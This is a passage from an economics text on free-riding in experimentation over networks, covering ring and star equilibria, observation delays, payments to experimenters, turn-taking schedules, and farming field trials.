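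*Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* (2016) shows that, when all agents have the same number of links, an equilibrium in which everyone contributes requires the least total effort. On the ring, everyone must see experiments at a rate of at least 0.1, and each experiment reaches three people, so the total rate cannot be below 10 × 0.1/3 = 0.33. But another equilibrium, in which every second agent experiments at rate 0.1, has a lower average loss. The five who experiment lose 0.20 each, and the other five, who each see two experimenters, lose only 0.05. The average is 0.125, compared with 0.133 when everyone contributes. The extra experiments help because free-riding had kept the total too low.

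### The hub that stops experimenting

The star has one equilibrium that is nearly as good as possible without a planner, and another that is hardly better than having no links. In the first, the hub experiments at rate 0.1 and loses 0.20, while each leaf loses 0.10. In the second, the leaves experiment, and each of the nine has to do so at rate 0.1 because no leaf can see another. Each leaf loses 0.20, as it would alone, while the hub sees experiments at a total rate of 0.9 and loses about 0.01.

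The good equilibrium is fragile. If the hub drops to 0.09, each leaf makes up the missing 0.01. The hub now gets 0.09 from the leaves together, so she cuts her own rate to 0.01. The leaves then go up to 0.09 each, the hub stops altogether, and the leaves end up at 0.1. This does not happen in the other equilibrium. If one leaf experiments less, the hub still sees plenty of experiments and runs none herself, so the leaf goes back to 0.1.

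In *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, Bervoets and Faure (2018) show that an equilibrium with no others arbitrarily close to it is stable if every free-rider has at least two contributing neighbours, and unstable otherwise. The star passes this test when the leaves experiment, because the hub has nine contributing neighbours, but fails when the hub experiments, because each leaf has only one. The ring passes when experimenters alternate. In the complete network, a small shock can move the agents from one equilibrium division of the work to another, so Bervoets and Faure test the whole set of these divisions together, and it is stable.

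The hub's equilibrium is stable, and is the only equilibrium, if the links are one-way so that the leaves see the hub's results but she never sees theirs. She then has to experiment at 0.1, and the leaves have no reason to experiment. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, prove that turning one-way links into two-way links never destroys an equilibrium in which every agent either contributes fully or free-rides. They conclude that encouraging reciprocity is "unambiguously welfare-enhancing". The star gives a reason to doubt this, because making its links two-way preserves the hub's equilibrium but also creates the leaves' equilibrium, which is worse and is the only one of the two that survives small shocks.

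New links can also do harm. In two separate stars of five agents, where each hub experiments, the average loss is 0.12. If the two hubs can see each other's results, they will not both go on experimenting, and when one stops, her four leaves have to start. The average loss in the best remaining equilibrium is 0.142. Bramoullé and Kranton had this effect in mind when they wrote that welfare can be higher when a network has holes.

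The planner would make the star's hub experiment at 0.316. This lowers the average loss to 0.063, the same as in the complete network, but with nine links instead of 45. But the hub then loses 0.316 + 0.032 = 0.35, well above the 0.20 she would lose with no links.

### When results arrive late

Now suppose that other agents' results take D periods to arrive and that each result is dated. If an agent is not experimenting and her neighbours experiment at a total rate of Y, she learns of a flip D + E periods after it happens, where E is the random wait for a neighbour's next experiment.

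What would one experiment of her own be worth? If the state flipped a periods ago and the news has not reached her, she saves the remaining D + E − a periods of being wrong. Adding this up over all values of a from 0 to D + E gives (D + E)²/2. The wait E has a mean of 1/Y and a mean square of 2/Y², and flips arrive at rate f, so the experiment is worth its cost of 1 if

f(D²/2 + D/Y + 1/Y²) > 1.

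With no delay, this is the earlier condition that Y must be below 0.1. With a delay of ten periods, she keeps experimenting until her neighbours' rate reaches 0.27. If the delay is longer than √(2/f), or about 14 periods, she never stops, even if her neighbours experiment all the time, because their news is always at least 14 periods old and a lone agent with a regular schedule would run her next experiment after 14 periods.

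The next table gives the symmetric equilibrium for ten agents in a complete network.

| Delay D | Neighbours' rate at which an agent stops | Each agent's rate in equilibrium | Loss in equilibrium | Loss under the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 0.132 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.021 | 0.150 | 0.139 |
| 20 | never | 0.063 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| No news at all | – | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

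Agents experiment more when links are slow. With a delay of 10 periods, each agent experiments twice as much as she would with no delay, and at 20 periods free-riding has practically disappeared because the others' results are nearly useless. Everyone also responds later to each change. In this network, agents are always better off with faster links. The slowness of the weak links in Acemoglu and colleagues' star network could help because nobody there experimented on purpose.

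A link that loses results has much the same effect as one that delays them. If each result reaches each of the other agents with probability 1/2, the ten agents experiment at 0.018 each and lose 0.118. Manso and Pourbabaee find the same response in their two-period model with two agents, where a less reliable connection lowers the belief at which both are willing to experiment.

It may be too simple to assume that agents experiment at a constant rate when they learn of one another's results after a delay. In *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles* (Gordon, Marlats and Ménager, 2021), partners work on a project that needs only one success, and they hear of one another's successes only after a delay. They alternate between full effort and rest. Agents who track a switching state might alternate in a similar way, which would change the figures in the table.

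### What the model leaves out

The ring figures assume that news stops at direct neighbours. In practice, a farmer who discovers a change switches seeds for good, and her neighbours copy her and pass the news on. If the news spread quickly, the ring would behave like the complete network, with less experimentation and a lower loss. If it took a season to cross each link, the ring would be more like a network with delays.

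Real trials are also noisy. If agents needed several to establish which seed is better, each round of experimentation would reduce payoffs by more, and by the square-root rule the rounds would be further apart. Agents who discount the future would experiment less than the model predicts. Agents whose best actions differ would learn less from one another, so they would free-ride less.

Finally, the agents choose a rate of experimentation once and cannot change it. They therefore cannot punish a neighbour who stops experimenting or reward one who continues, and most remedies for free-riding depend on such punishments or rewards.

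### Paying the experimenter

The simplest remedy is to pay an agent for the part of the benefit that goes to others. In the complete network of ten, the payment is nine-tenths of the cost of each experiment. She then bears 0.1 of the cost, so she wants more experiments until f/X² falls to 0.1, which happens at the planner's rate of 0.316. In the ring, the right payment is two-thirds of the cost.

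In the star, each of the nine leaves could pay the hub 0.1 per experiment. The hub would then choose on her own to experiment at a rate of 0.316, and after the payments each of the ten agents would lose 0.063. The arrangement would withstand small shocks, since the leaves would see far more experiments than it takes to keep them idle. But it would not get the group out of the bad equilibrium. If the leaves were already experimenting at 0.1 each, the hub would see a total rate of 0.9 and would not experiment even with the payments, so the leaves would have to stop first.

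Elliott and Golub (2019), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, give a general test of efficiency for such problems. They represent the marginal benefits that agents create for one another as a weighted network, and prove that an outcome is efficient when the network's largest eigenvalue is 1. When all agents are alike and all linked, that eigenvalue is the sum of the weights on one agent's links. At the planner's rate, an extra experiment gives each of the other nine agents a benefit of 0.1 and leaves the experimenter with a net loss of 0.9. The weight on each link is therefore 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and the nine weights sum to 1, as the test requires.

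Sharing the hub's cost moves the free-rider problem from experimenting to paying. If one leaf refuses to contribute while the other eight still pay, the hub's share of the cost doubles and she cuts her rate to 0.22. The leaf who refused loses 0.045, less than the 0.063 she lost when she paid. Somebody therefore has to collect the money, or the rules have to make refusal unattractive. *Local public good provisioning in networks* (2012) proposes a mechanism that does the second, since no equilibrium of Bramoullé and Kranton's game reaches the social optimum by itself.

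The reward can be social instead of monetary. *Superstars Need Social Benefits* (Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects formed their own links and the efficient network was a star. Networks were more stable and more efficient when subjects gained a social benefit from having others link to them.

Researchers have also tested rewards in the field. J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi* describes a trial that promoted pit planting, which only about 12% of farmers had heard of, and a composting method. The researchers chose certain farmers to spread the word and offered some of them rewards for performance. *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019) reports that the rewards affected both how much effort these farmers made and whether they adopted the methods themselves.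 An earlier version of the paper found that small rewards were enough, and that farmers were most persuaded by people whose conditions resembled their own. A hub with unusually good land may therefore be a poor choice of experimenter. The methods were new to the farmers but already familiar to the researchers, so the trial does not show whether rewards would keep people repeating an experiment for years in case the answer had changed.

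### Assigning and taking turns

A group that can assign experiments can also space them out. If ten fully connected agents together run one experiment every W periods, their total loss is 1/W + 10fW/2, because each flip goes unnoticed for W/2 periods on average. The best interval is √(2/(10f)), or about 4.5 periods, and each agent loses 0.045. This is lower than the planner's 0.063, which is based on random timing. If the agents take turns, each experiments only once every 45 periods.

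When her turn comes, an agent would still rather skip it and save the cost of 1. Suppose the others respond to a skipped turn by abandoning the schedule and returning to the equilibrium, in which everyone loses 0.11. By a rough calculation, she then does better to take her turn as long as she discounts the future by less than about 8% per period. The agents can enforce the schedule this way without an outside authority, but they must be able to see when someone skips.

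A changing state makes such agreements easier to keep in one respect. In the fixed-state game with decisive successes, the threat to stop experimenting became ineffective as the trials neared their end. When the state keeps switching, the trials never end, so an agent who skips her turn always has later benefits to lose.

Taking turns does not help in the star. A leaf's experiments reach only the hub, so the other eight leaves would learn nothing during her turn. The hub has to experiment every time, and the leaves have to compensate her if she is to experiment as much as the planner would like without ending up worse off than she would be alone.
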